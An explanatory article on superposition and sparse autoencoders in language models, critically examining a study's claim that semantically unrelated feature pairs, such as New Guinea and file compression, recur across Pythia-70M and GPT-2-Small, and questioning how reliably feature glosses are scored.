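# Unintuitive feature pairs shared across language models

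## Features, superposition and the finding in question

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, try to work out which properties of the text these numbers represent. They call each such property a *feature*. A model may have one feature for French text, another for the names of months, and another for closing brackets. Features that lie close together inside a model often have an obvious relation, as features for different months do. But some have no obvious relation. For example, in two small language models, a feature for references to "New Guinea" lies close to a feature for file formats and file compression.

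Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, give that pair as one of a very large number that recur in both Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small. They presented the paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. The researchers asked two other language models to look for a connection between New Guinea and file compression, and both answered that there was none. The reason the pair is puzzling has to do with how a model stores its features, particularly how much room it has for them.

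### Features, neurons and directions

A neuron is one output coordinate of a layer, and its activation is that coordinate's value for a given input. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) defines *activation space* as the vector space of all the neuron values in a layer, so a layer with d neurons has a d-dimensional activation space. In Pythia-70M, d is 512, so each token at each layer corresponds to a point with 512 coordinates.

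In the simplest arrangement, each feature would have its own neuron. Some neurons in image models come close to this, such as those that respond only to curves, but they seem to be rare in language models. Many neurons in language models are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces the study of concepts spread over many units back to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986.

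A feature that has no neuron of its own can still have a *direction* in activation space. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, which represent words as vectors. If you take the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the result lies near "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a representation linear if every feature has a direction and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. A neuron is the special case of a direction along one axis.

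The word "feature" is still used loosely. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They leaned towards the third, and objected to the second because it would exclude whatever a model has discovered and people have not. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four current uses (a neuron, a direction, an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and a component of a circuit) and describes the dictionary sense as dominant. Gong and colleagues also use the dictionary sense, so a feature in their work is in practice a direction in activation space that a sparse autoencoder has found.

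### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, so that its activation space is a flat sheet of paper. Draw one arrow from the centre to the right and another straight up. The two are perpendicular, and a step along one changes nothing along the other, so two features can share the sheet without disturbing each other. Now add a third arrow. Wherever it points, it leans towards or away from at least one of the first two. The most even arrangement puts the three arrows 120 degrees apart, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them is then −1/2. (A cosine of 0 means no overlap, and 1 means the same direction.)

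Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with colours. They assign the three arrows to red, green and blue, and represent any mixture as the sum of the arrows in the right proportions. Because two coordinates now represent three quantities, some different mixtures land on the same point. For example, a dark red, with red at one third and no green or blue, lands on the same point as a salmon pink with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. If no colour may contain more than two of the three ingredients, each point corresponds to only one mixture, but this rules out salmon and white.

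This limit on how many features occur at once is called *sparsity*, and text comes close to satisfying it. Most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King or belong to a clause about music. In *superposition*, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, and sparsity makes this workable. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were present most of the time, the networks stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the networks kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. The overlap made an active feature look like a faint trace of its neighbours, but a simple non-linear step at the output could cut small false readings to zero. The researchers thought it very unclear how much of this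 would generalise to real networks.

Real layers have far more room than a sheet of paper, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A formula called the Welch–Rankin bound makes this precise. However well one arranges n directions in d dimensions, the largest overlap between any two of them, ignoring its sign, is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}}$$

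For three directions in two dimensions, this gives 1/2, as in the drawing. For the 32,768 directions in 512 dimensions that Gong and colleagues studied in Pythia-70M, it gives about 0.04. They used a cosine of 0.4 as the threshold for a closely overlapping pair.

So a shortage of room forces some overlap, but not nearly that much between any particular two features, though trained networks may fall short of the theoretical optimum. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that overlap can also help a network reconstruct features that tend to occur together, such as "December" and "Christmas". New Guinea and file compression do not obviously occur together.

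### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody knows in advance which directions in a model's activation space are features. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to propose some. It takes an activation vector **a** from one place in the model and encodes it as a much longer vector **f**, with one entry per feature:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{Act}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

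Act is a function that sets weak entries to zero, so that only a few features are active on any one token. The SAE then decodes **f** into an approximation of the original vector:

$$\bar{\mathbf{a}} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Each column of the matrix W<sub>dec</sub> is one feature's *decoder direction*, the vector that the SAE adds to its reconstruction when the feature is active. Gong and colleagues scale these columns to unit length and define the *interference* between two features as the cosine between their columns.

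The SAE is trained to minimize a loss with two terms. The first is the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of all the feature activations, each multiplied by the length of its decoder direction, which penalizes every feature the SAE uses. Without the multiplication by length, training could reduce this penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate. Researchers have to choose the size of the dictionary and a constant that sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity.

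An SAE produces a list of candidate features. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on every layer of Pythia-70M and reported that the reconstructions missed 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the activations. The features also do not always have a single clear meaning. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAEs and their features, describes one Pythia-70M feature as "references to locations and numbers". Gong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that SAE features are unstable and vary with dictionary size and training settings.

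### The design of the study

The researchers used existing SAEs, and picked Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small because Neuronpedia had SAEs for all the main components of every layer in these two models. Each SAE has 32,768 features. For Pythia-70M that is 64 features per dimension, a ratio that *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj et al., 2026) also reports for a Pythia SAE from the same collection. According to the configuration Neuronpedia gives for a Pythia-70M SAE, it was trained on the Pile, a large mixed corpus, and its activation function is ReLU, which zeroes negative values. For GPT-2-Small, Neuronpedia hosts OpenAI SAEs that were trained on web pages and use TopK, which keeps only the strongest few entries. A pair that appears in both models therefore does so despite differences in the SAEs' training data and activation functions, as well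 as in the models themselves.

Gong and colleagues distinguish three spaces. In the space of human meaning, "boat" is near "ship" and far from "tax". The activation space of a layer has the neurons as its axes. The space of sparse features has one axis for each entry in the SAE's dictionary. Nobody can measure positions in human meaning directly, so the researchers used a computer to compare *glosses* instead. A gloss is a short description of a feature that a language model writes after reading the texts that activate the feature most. They claim that two features can be far apart in meaning and have separate dictionary entries, but still point in similar directions in activation space.

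After finding such pairs, the researchers tested whether pushing a model towards one feature also moved its next-token predictions towards the other. They did this by adding the feature's direction to the activations, by adding a direction computed from single tokens, and by putting text that activates the feature into the prompt. In a separate experiment, they turned individual neurons up or down. They then tested material from the features that overlapped in both small models on three larger ones, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Finally, they asked DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5-mini whether the two features in each shared pair were related, even indirectly.

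The researchers released their code but withheld the catalogue of shared directions, saying that publishing it would make the weaknesses they describe easier to exploit. Other teams can repeat the procedure but cannot examine the original list.

Gong and colleagues conclude that language models have a "stable, cross-model polysemantic organization that is often opaque to semantic intuition". They put it more bluntly on their conference slide, writing that superposition "is NOT random". In 2022, Elhage and colleagues had asked whether polysemantic neurons should group the same features together across models. *Signal in the Noise* reports that something like this does happen, contrary to accounts that treat polysemanticity as a by-product of training with no deeper pattern.

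### Five premises

The conclusion needs all of the following to be true:

1. The two features are close in activation space.
2. Their meanings are unrelated.
3. The same pair occurs in another model.
4. The recurrence is not an artefact of the method or an accident.
5. People cannot see the link.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. Closeness is measured by the cosine between two SAE decoder directions. It seems the safest claim because a cosine is easy to compute, but if the SAE has captured a feature poorly, the angle describes the SAE and may not describe the model.

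Whether a feature pair recurs across models depends on what counts as the same feature. The activation spaces of Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small have no axes in common, so directions in one can't be compared directly with directions in the other. Gong and colleagues instead matched features by the similarity of their descriptions, but two features with similar descriptions may respond to rather different text. A matched pair could therefore be real in each model but consist of different features.

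Even a correct match might be a coincidence. A dictionary of 32,768 features contains about 537 million possible pairs, and each model has many such dictionaries, so a large count of shared pairs means little unless it is compared with a *chance baseline*. This baseline is the number of shared pairs the same procedure finds after the correspondence between the models is scrambled, for example by shuffling the glosses.

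The New Guinea pair shows how the premises about meaning could fail while the rest hold. Papua New Guinea is usually abbreviated PNG, which is also the name of a compressed image format. If one or both features respond to those three letters, the overlap is real and not accidental, and it should appear in any model trained on enough web text. But the two features would then be related in a way that a person could explain in a sentence. This explanation is uncertain. No abbreviation appears in the glosses, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5-mini, which were given the glosses and five strongly activating texts for each feature, still found no link. That is some evidence against the explanation, though either model may have missed the connection.

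A pair of features might also be opaque without being unrelated, if the two have a real relation that hardly anyone would notice. Gong and colleagues hope for cases like this when they propose the shared pairs as a source of testable hypotheses about what models have learned. Establishing that a pair is opaque would take human judges, but both annotators in the study were language models.

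## What it means for two features to be close in activation space

Suppose feature A is active at a strength of 10, and its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with feature B's, the threshold that Gong and colleagues use for a close pair. The SAE then adds ten times A's unit-length direction to its reconstruction, which contributes 10 × 0.4 = 4 units along B's direction. Measuring B by projecting onto its direction therefore gives a reading of 4, even if the text has nothing to do with B.

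This error may not occur in the SAE itself, because its encoder has separate weights and filters out weak entries, so a reading of 4 may become zero. The language model's later layers receive the whole sum of directions without this filter, and only experiments can show whether they respond to the part along B.

Calling two features, A and B, close overstates their similarity if the cosine between their directions is 0.4. The angle is about 66 degrees, which is nearer to a right angle than to alignment. Only 16 per cent of the squared length of A's direction lies along B, and the rest is perpendicular to it.

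### How unusual a cosine of 0.4 is

Two directions picked at random in d dimensions have a cosine of zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. In the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M this is about 0.044, so a cosine of 0.4 is nine standard deviations from zero. Among the dictionary's 537 million pairs, some will overlap more than usual by luck. A standard approximation for the largest cosine among N random pairs is

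$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{d}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 20.1}{512}} \approx 0.28$$

which if anything is slightly too high. Random placement would therefore not produce even one pair above 0.4.

Unlike random directions, SAE directions are trained to fit the activations that real text produces, and related features tend to have somewhat similar directions. In one layer of Pythia-70M, Gong and colleagues found that 14.5 per cent of feature pairs had a cosine of 0.1 or more, compared with about 1 per cent expected for random directions. Cosines above 0.4 were still rare. When the researchers grouped features by interference, using 0.4 as the threshold, the vast majority of groups contained a single feature.

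The chance calculation rules out only random placement. For example, two features may overlap because both contain some third component, even if neither feature's gloss mentions it. If A and B each have a cosine of 0.63 with a third direction and are otherwise perpendicular, the cosine between them is 0.63², or about 0.4. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that such composite features are common. They trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first, and many of those directions broke down into combinations of features from a smaller SAE.

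The result also depends on how one measures angles. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the ordinary cosine with one that uses the matrix (DDᵀ)⁻¹, where D holds all the decoder directions. This gives less weight to the parts of activation space where many directions bunch together, and by this measure the directions in trained dictionaries are approximately perpendicular. A pair with an ordinary cosine of 0.4 might therefore hardly overlap under the other measure. Which measure is more relevant depends on how later layers use the activations, which can't be determined from the dictionary's geometry alone.

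### Overlap, co-occurrence and shared neurons

Two features can have a high cosine similarity and never be active on the same tokens. Superposition causes the least interference in this case, because falsely detecting one of the features does little harm if the context shows that it is absent. Features can also be active together often and still have perpendicular directions, as may be true of a feature for French place names and one for text in brackets. To find out whether two features occur together, one has to count the tokens on which both are active.

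A high cosine also does not mean that the features share a particular neuron. The cosine is calculated by multiplying the two directions' coordinates on each neuron and adding up the products. A cosine of 0.4 can come from 512 products that average less than 0.001 each. Two features can also both depend heavily on one neuron and still have a cosine of zero, if the products on the other neurons cancel the product on that one.

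In a separate study of shared neurons, Gong and colleagues merged features with similar meanings into clusters, then counted how many clusters each neuron was connected to, ignoring connections weaker than 0.2. If that strength is the direction's coordinate on the neuron, a neuron shared by two features that only just pass the threshold adds 0.04 to their similarity, a tenth of the similarity required for a close pair. More than a third of the strongly connected neurons were connected to only one or two clusters, but a few "super-neurons" were connected to over 500. Amplifying a super-neuron changed the model's output far more than amplifying other neurons did, but switching it off changed the output less than switching off a less polysemantic neuron. Part of this asymmetry comes from the sizes of the interventions, because switching a neuron off changes its activation by 100 per cent, while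 the researchers amplified activations by up to 20 times.

Two features with overlapping directions do not necessarily have similar effects on what the model writes. The later layers are non-linear and might respond mainly to the 84 per cent of A that does not overlap with B, so the only way to find out whether the effects are similar is to intervene on the features.

### Steering along a neighbouring direction

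In the main within-model experiment, Gong and colleagues picked 180 target features in Pythia-70M and 480 in GPT-2-Small. For each target, they chose other features from the same layer in five bands of interference: 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.3, 0.3 to 0.4, and 0.4 to 1. This gave about 2,700 steering features in Pythia-70M and 7,200 in GPT-2-Small. To keep the features unrelated in meaning, they excluded any whose gloss was too similar to the target's, and they repeated the analysis with four similarity cut-offs, from 0.4 down to 0.15.

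Every target needed partners in all five bands. Most features have no close neighbour, so the targets came from an unusual minority, and the results may not hold for a typical feature.

DeepSeek-V3 wrote three unfinished sentences for each target, designed so that the next word would be the token that activates the target most. For "London", one of them was "After a long flight, we finally arrived in". The researchers then added a multiple of the neighbouring feature's direction to the activations and recorded how the next-token probabilities changed. They scored each set of probabilities O against the target's most strongly activating tokens, T, as follows:

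$$c(O,T) = \sum_{t} O(t)\,\max_{s \in T}\cos(E_t, E_s)$$

Here t runs over the whole vocabulary, and E is the vector the model uses to represent a token at its input. Each possible next token contributes to the score in proportion to its probability and its similarity to the nearest target token. The effect of steering is the relative change in this score.

Suppose the only target token is "London", and the model gives "Paris" and "the" a probability of 0.5 each. Their similarities to "London" are 0.6 and 0.1, so the score is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. If steering raises "Paris" to 0.7 and lowers "the" to 0.3, the score rises by 29 per cent to 0.45, although "London" is no more likely than before. A second measure avoids this by adding up the probabilities of the target tokens.

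On both measures, steering had more effect when the interference was higher. This held in regressions that controlled for gloss similarity and layer type, so slight differences in how related the glosses were do not seem to explain the result. In one example, the target was a feature for geographical locations. Steering Pythia-70M along a feature for particular surnames made it more likely to continue "In the next week, we will go to" with "Berlin" (up 2.5 percentage points) or "London" (up 1.2).

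The example also shows that the gloss filter gives only a weak guarantee. Surnames and place names are both capitalized proper nouns, and many surnames are place names. In a GPT-2-Small example, the target was a feature for expressions of sadness, but steering made the continuation of "After hearing the bad news, she felt incredibly" more cheerful. "Grateful", "blessed" and "excited" became more likely, and "bad" and "guilty" became less likely. Words for opposite emotions appear in similar contexts and often have similar vectors, so the main measure can count such a shift as a move towards sadness.

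The choice of steering strength also inflates the effects. Gong and colleagues tried multiples from −20 to 20 on each sentence and kept whichever gave the greatest improvement. Almost any direction, including a random one, will appear to help under this procedure. The comparison between bands is still informative as long as every band went through the same search, but the absolute size of an effect is close to a best case. Also, if the best multiple for a sentence was negative, the model moved towards the target when the researchers pushed it away from the neighbouring feature, which is the opposite of what a positive cosine predicts.

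### Weak effects in GPT-2-Small

On the main measure, steering was roughly a hundred times less effective in GPT-2-Small than in Pythia-70M. One possible reason is that GPT-2-Small has more layers in which a disturbance could fade. But in a smaller test of this explanation, steering had a larger effect in Gemma-2-2B, which is deeper still, than in GPT-2-Small, so depth can't be the whole explanation. The three models were comparable on the second measure, so part of the gap comes from how the effect is scored.

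Another part of the gap between the models comes from features that do not steer at all. Gong and colleagues steered the model along each target's *own* direction and discarded the targets for which this had too little effect. The average effect of steering along neighbouring features then rose about fivefold in Pythia-70M and a hundredfold in GPT-2-Small, which narrowed the gap to a factor of about ten. Many of GPT-2-Small's decoder directions therefore have little influence on the tokens that supposedly define them. A high cosine with such a direction is weak evidence about the model's behaviour, because steering along even an identical direction would have no visible effect.

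### Token gradients and the causal claim

Another steering experiment used gradients instead of decoder directions. Each steering vector was a gradient computed at the token that most strongly activates a feature, giving the direction of change to which the model's activations are most sensitive there. The effects were about ten times as large as with decoder directions, but they hardly depended on interference. Features in the lowest interference band moved the output towards the target about as well as features in the highest. The gradient from the target feature's own token even worked less well than the gradients from its supposedly unrelated neighbours.

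This result counts against the idea that one feature influences another because their directions overlap. If overlap were the main mechanism, the stronger intervention should have shown it more clearly. Gong and colleagues suggest that token gradients are not tied to the interference levels that the SAE defines, and that SAE features are themselves somewhat arbitrary. The first point is reasonable because a gradient vector computed from a token of feature A is not A's decoder direction, so the cosine between A and B doesn't determine how much the gradient overlaps with B. One could test this by sorting the gradient vectors by their cosine with the target direction. If the effect rose with that cosine, overlap could still explain the influence.

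Alternatively, strong pushes in many directions may raise the target's score. The sentences are written to lead up to the target token, so similar words are already among the likely continuations, and the search over strengths selects whichever push happens to favour them. The target's own gradient performed worst, which fits this explanation better than one based on overlapping features.

Adding text to the prompt is closer to ordinary use than direct steering is, because the model computes all the activations itself. Prepending snippets that activate a neighbouring feature had a weaker effect on the main measure than direct steering, but the effect still rose with interference. A separate test on kinds of target token, such as locations and scientific terms, gave less consistent results. In Pythia-70M, tokens from high-interference features brought a location into the model's top 30 predictions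 36.9 per cent of the time, compared with 35.1 per cent for random tokens. For scientific terms, random tokens did better, at 28.6 per cent compared with 23.1 per cent.

The decoder-direction experiment therefore supports only the narrow causal claim that pushing the model's activations along one direction affects a target more when the two directions overlap more. This is partly arithmetic, since if A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.4, a push of 10 along A is also a push of 4 along B. The experiment doesn't show that A influences B when the model processes text without intervention.

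### Overlap that comes from the SAE

An SAE can produce overlapping directions even when the model's own features do not overlap. The mildest case is *feature splitting*, in which a larger dictionary divides one feature into several narrower ones, such as "algebra" and "geometry" in place of "maths". These narrower features often lie close together, but their glosses should also be similar, so the filter on meaning should remove most of them.

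*Feature absorption* is harder to spot. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) explains it with the word "short", which starts with S. An accurate SAE would use two features for this token, "short" and "starts with S". But training penalises using more features, so the SAE adds the "starts with S" direction to its "short" feature and stops activating "starts with S" on that word, which leaves the reconstruction just as good.

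The researchers demonstrated this with four artificial features that were exactly perpendicular. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only alongside another, the SAE learned the sum of the two as a single decoder direction. If the two parts have equal weight, this direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the general feature's direction, although the true features have a cosine of zero. Two specific features that each absorb the same general one would have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, enough to pass the 0.4 threshold, even though their glosses could describe quite different words.

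In real models the shares may be much smaller. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. But in their detailed Gemma-2-2B example, the "short" feature had a cosine of only 0.12 with an independently trained "starts with S" direction. Its activation, about five times that of the general feature, made up for the small cosine. If two features each had a cosine of 0.12 with a common component, that component would add only about 0.014 to the cosine between them. Absorption on this scale can't explain a cosine above 0.4 unless the two features share many such components.

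An SAE may also have too few features for everything the model represents. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that such an SAE blends correlated features, because representing several features badly can give a smaller reconstruction error than representing one well. They tested real SAEs by adding 64 new features to a trained dictionary and continuing the training. The old features lost parts of the new ones, as expected if they had been blended. In one case, a new feature for style sheets in web pages took over a component of an existing feature for the HTML attribute that links to them. The blending was much worse in dictionaries with 4,096 features or fewer, but still present at 65,536, the largest size tested. The dictionaries in *Signal in the Noise* have 32,768 features, which is between those sizes. Pythia-70M is far smaller than the models in the hedging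 study and may have fewer features to represent, so blending may affect it less.

The number of features an SAE activates per token also affects the directions it learns. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested SAEs on five perpendicular artificial features, of which two were present on average. An SAE that could use two at a time recovered them perfectly. One limited to an average of 1.8 mixed them, even though it started from the correct solution. Features that tended to occur together picked up positive components of each other, and those that tended not to picked up negative ones. The researchers expect, for example, that a feature for French poetry would contain a meaningless negative component of "Harry Potter".

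Negative components of this kind could produce the sort of pair that puzzled Gong and colleagues. Suppose a feature for French poetry and a feature for tax law both have a negative Harry Potter component. The product of two negatives is positive, so this shared component raises the features' cosine similarity, even though they have in common only what they exclude. A single component of −0.1 in each would add only 0.01 to the cosine, but forty of them would add 0.4. Because the text determines which topics exclude each other, similar blends could appear in SAEs for different models.

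Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average size of the cosine between decoder directions as a warning sign of a badly fitted SAE. In their artificial data it was lowest when the SAE used the correct number of features, and in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B it rose sharply when the number fell below about 200. Many public SAEs on Neuronpedia use fewer than 100. They caution that the measure is better at ruling out bad settings than at finding the best one. The right number for Pythia-70M could well be lower than for these larger models. Still, Gong and colleagues treat closeness between decoder directions as a property of the language model rather than a sign of a poor fit.

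To separate the two, one could train several SAEs on the same layer with different sizes and sparsity settings, and keep only the pairs that stay close in all of them. Even changing the random seed would remove some pairs, since Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that many features do not reappear under a different seed. Gong and colleagues did not make this comparison.

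### Training the overlap away

One can test the effect of overlap by changing it, rather than by comparing pairs that already overlap to different degrees. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) added a penalty to SAE training that grows with the squared cosines between decoder directions. They placed the SAE after layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, so that all information had to pass through it. They then fine-tuned the rest of the model on mathematics problems so that it could adapt to the new directions.

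They also derived a limit on how much interference can distort an intervention. In their idealized model, a push of size δ on one feature spills over onto the others by a total squared amount of

$$\delta^2 \sum_{k \neq j} \cos^2(\mathbf{f}_j,\mathbf{f}_k)$$

where **f**<sub>j</sub> is the direction of the feature being pushed. For a push of 10 and a single neighbour at a cosine of 0.4, this is 16, the square of the 4 units in the example at the start of this section. The resulting error in the output can be no larger than a constant times this spill-over plus the interference that was there already. The limit was loose in their numerical example, so it guarantees less distortion with less overlap but does not predict how much less.

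Miller and colleagues found 12 features for male first names and swapped one for another while the model solved word problems. A perfect swap would change the name without affecting the reasoning. They tried every ordered pair of names on 30 problems, for a total of 3,960 cases. With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in the answer 74.9 per cent of the time, compared with 62.2 per cent without a penalty, and answer accuracy did not change significantly. In a repetition of the experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, new names also appeared more often with a stronger penalty.

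Other measures improved less regularly. Compared with no penalty, the strongest penalty made the text after a swap slightly more similar to the original text, but the two intermediate penalties made it less similar. The most heavily penalized SAE also used only about two thirds as many features as the unpenalized one, so some of the reduction in overlap may come from having fewer directions to fit in the same space.

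Even so, this is better evidence that overlap affects interventions than the steering experiments in Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, because the features kept their meanings while the angles between them changed. It also suggests that a model can do without much of the overlap, at least on grade-school mathematics and after retraining. But the swaps were between features with related meanings, such as one name for another or, in further tests, one animal or location for another. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a pair like New Guinea and file compression were forced apart.

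## What a written description of a feature captures

New Guinea and file compression look like an odd pair because of the glosses, the words that describe the two features. For their main experiments, Gong and colleagues used glosses written by GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. A gloss's accuracy depends on which texts its writer was given, what the prompt asked for, and whether one sentence can describe the feature at all.

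### Making a gloss

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes an early version of the procedure. The researchers took a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of a web-text corpus and recorded the feature's activation on every token. They rescaled the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10 and selected the 20 fragments with the highest activations. They then showed GPT-4 five of these fragments, with each token's activation, and asked it to suggest when the feature is active.

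Gong and colleagues print a similar prompt, which they used with DeepSeek-V3. It contains the five texts that activate the feature most, with the active words marked. They tell the model that each neuron responds to "some particular word or concept" and ask for one sentence of at most 32 words. The description should be general and not just repeat the marked words, though it may mention several points if the texts have little in common.

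The instruction to be general helps when the marked words are "January", "March" and "June", because "names of months" is a better description than a list. It can hurt when the feature responds to a particular string of letters. The best description is then the string itself, but a model that avoids repeating it may describe the topic of the texts instead.

### Scoring a gloss

Researchers usually test a description by checking how well it predicts the feature's activations on other texts. In *simulation*, a language model uses the description to predict the feature's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no linear relation. Simulation takes a lot of computation because the model has to make a prediction for each token.

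Two other tests take less compute than simulation and require only yes-or-no answers from a language model. In *detection*, the model reads the gloss and a text, and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the text. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the text are marked, and the model decides whether they are the ones the gloss describes. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that fuzzing agrees best with simulation, but that a gloss can do well on it by naming the right token even if it leaves out the context. For example, suppose a feature is active on "of" only in the names of universities, and its gloss is "the word 'of'". The gloss would do well on fuzzing, because "of" is marked in the activating texts and other words are probably marked in the rest. It would do badly on detection, because nearly every English text contains "of".

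The choice of test texts matters as much as the type of test. Suppose a feature is active in 100 texts, and we compare these with 100 texts in which it is inactive:

| Content of the text | Number of texts | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| New Guinea | 10 | 10 |
| New Guinea | 20 | 2 |
| Other islands | 70 | 2 |
| Anything else | 100 | 0 |

A language model is given the five texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes the description "references to New Guinea". In a test on the other five strong texts and five inactive ones, the description matches all the strong texts and none of the inactive ones. On the full set, it still matches no inactive texts, but it matches only 30 of the 100 active ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on active and inactive texts, is (100 + 30)/2 = 65 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

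Simulation scoring penalizes a description less for the texts it misses. If the simulator predicts 10 for every text about New Guinea and 0 for the others, its predictions have a correlation of 0.62 with the actual activations over all 200 texts. The ten strong activations largely determine this score, so it is fairly high even though the description misses 70 per cent of the texts that activate the feature.

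Scoring on random text would avoid this emphasis on strong activations, but most features are active so rarely that a small random sample would contain few or no strong examples. The 2023 procedure scored each description on only 640 tokens, so its developers normally used an even mix of top-activating and random fragments.

### Errors in high-scoring glosses

The best-known check of such scores concerns neurons rather than SAE features. OpenAI researchers had used GPT-4 to write descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. About 1,700 of these descriptions, the top 0.6 per cent, had a simulation score of at least 0.8. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 of them in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*.

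For each description, they generated sentences containing words that fitted it and checked whether the neuron was active. They also searched a corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fitted the description. The neurons were active on 64 per cent of the words that fitted their descriptions. For example, a neuron described as "color-related words" was active on "violet" but not on "magenta". The descriptions covered only half of the text that activated the neurons. Among these 300 descriptions, those with higher simulation scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1).

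Huang and colleagues explain how a poor gloss can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its gloss is "years 2000 and 2001", so the gloss is wrong about one of the two words it covers. The scoring set had five top-activating texts, all of which would contain "2000", and five random ones. If "2001" occurs in one text in a thousand, the chance that any of the random texts contains it is about 0.5 per cent, so the test would almost never reveal the mistake. The same test would also miss the error in the New Guinea example, where the gloss was too narrow rather than too broad.

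These figures do not apply directly to SAE features. Single neurons are often polysemantic, which makes them harder to describe, and the descriptions date from 2023. But the sampling problem affects any feature description written from only the strongest examples.

More recent studies also show the writer weaker activations. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) divided each feature's activations into ten bands by strength and used four examples from each. For the imaginary New Guinea feature, about 28 of the 40 examples would be about other islands, and the writer would almost certainly notice them. This largely removes the bias towards strong examples, although very weak activations may be noise and could make the description vaguer. By contrast, the DeepSeek-V3 prompt in Gong and colleagues used only top-activating texts.

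A score can also be high for reasons unrelated to the gloss. Neuronpedia stores fuzzing tests for an SAE on GPT-2-Small. In these tests, a program marks an average of 3.6 tokens in each non-activating text, compared with 1.9 in each activating one. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, wrote a rule that only counts the marks, without using the gloss or the words of the text. It answers "no" if the count matches the number the program uses for non-activating texts. Its balanced accuracy was 96.9 per cent, compared with 83.8 per cent for the language models that read the glosses.

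The language models do not seem to have depended on this shortcut. When Chen gave matching marks to the two kinds of text, the counting rule's accuracy fell to chance, but a Llama model's changed by only a tenth of a percentage point. In a test on 49 features, Chen cut fresh text at random points and asked a commercial model called Jev to predict the activations. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the actual activations when it was given the right glosses, and 0.01 when the glosses were shuffled. Glosses therefore contain information about their features, but a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation in activation, much less than the fuzzing scores might suggest.

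### Glosses for random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether an untrained model's features are hard to describe, as one would expect if a gloss described something a model had learned. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, and trained SAEs on the activations. For each SAE, they sampled 100 features and had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write and test the glosses.

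In many settings, the fuzzing scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones. They fell almost to chance only in a control where each occurrence of a word entered the network as a new random vector. The scores therefore seem to depend on a word having the same vector each time. A random network scrambles a given word's vector in much the same way every time, so an SAE can still find a direction for that word. In one network with random weights but trained word vectors, a feature was active on "small", and its description correctly mentioned adjectives of size.

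Other glosses made features sound much more abstract than they were. One feature in a fully random network had the gloss "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". Its three strongest examples were "Starkville", a lighting company called "Stark Raving Solutions", and "Tony Stark". The feature was active on the token "Stark", and the random network had learned nothing about authority.

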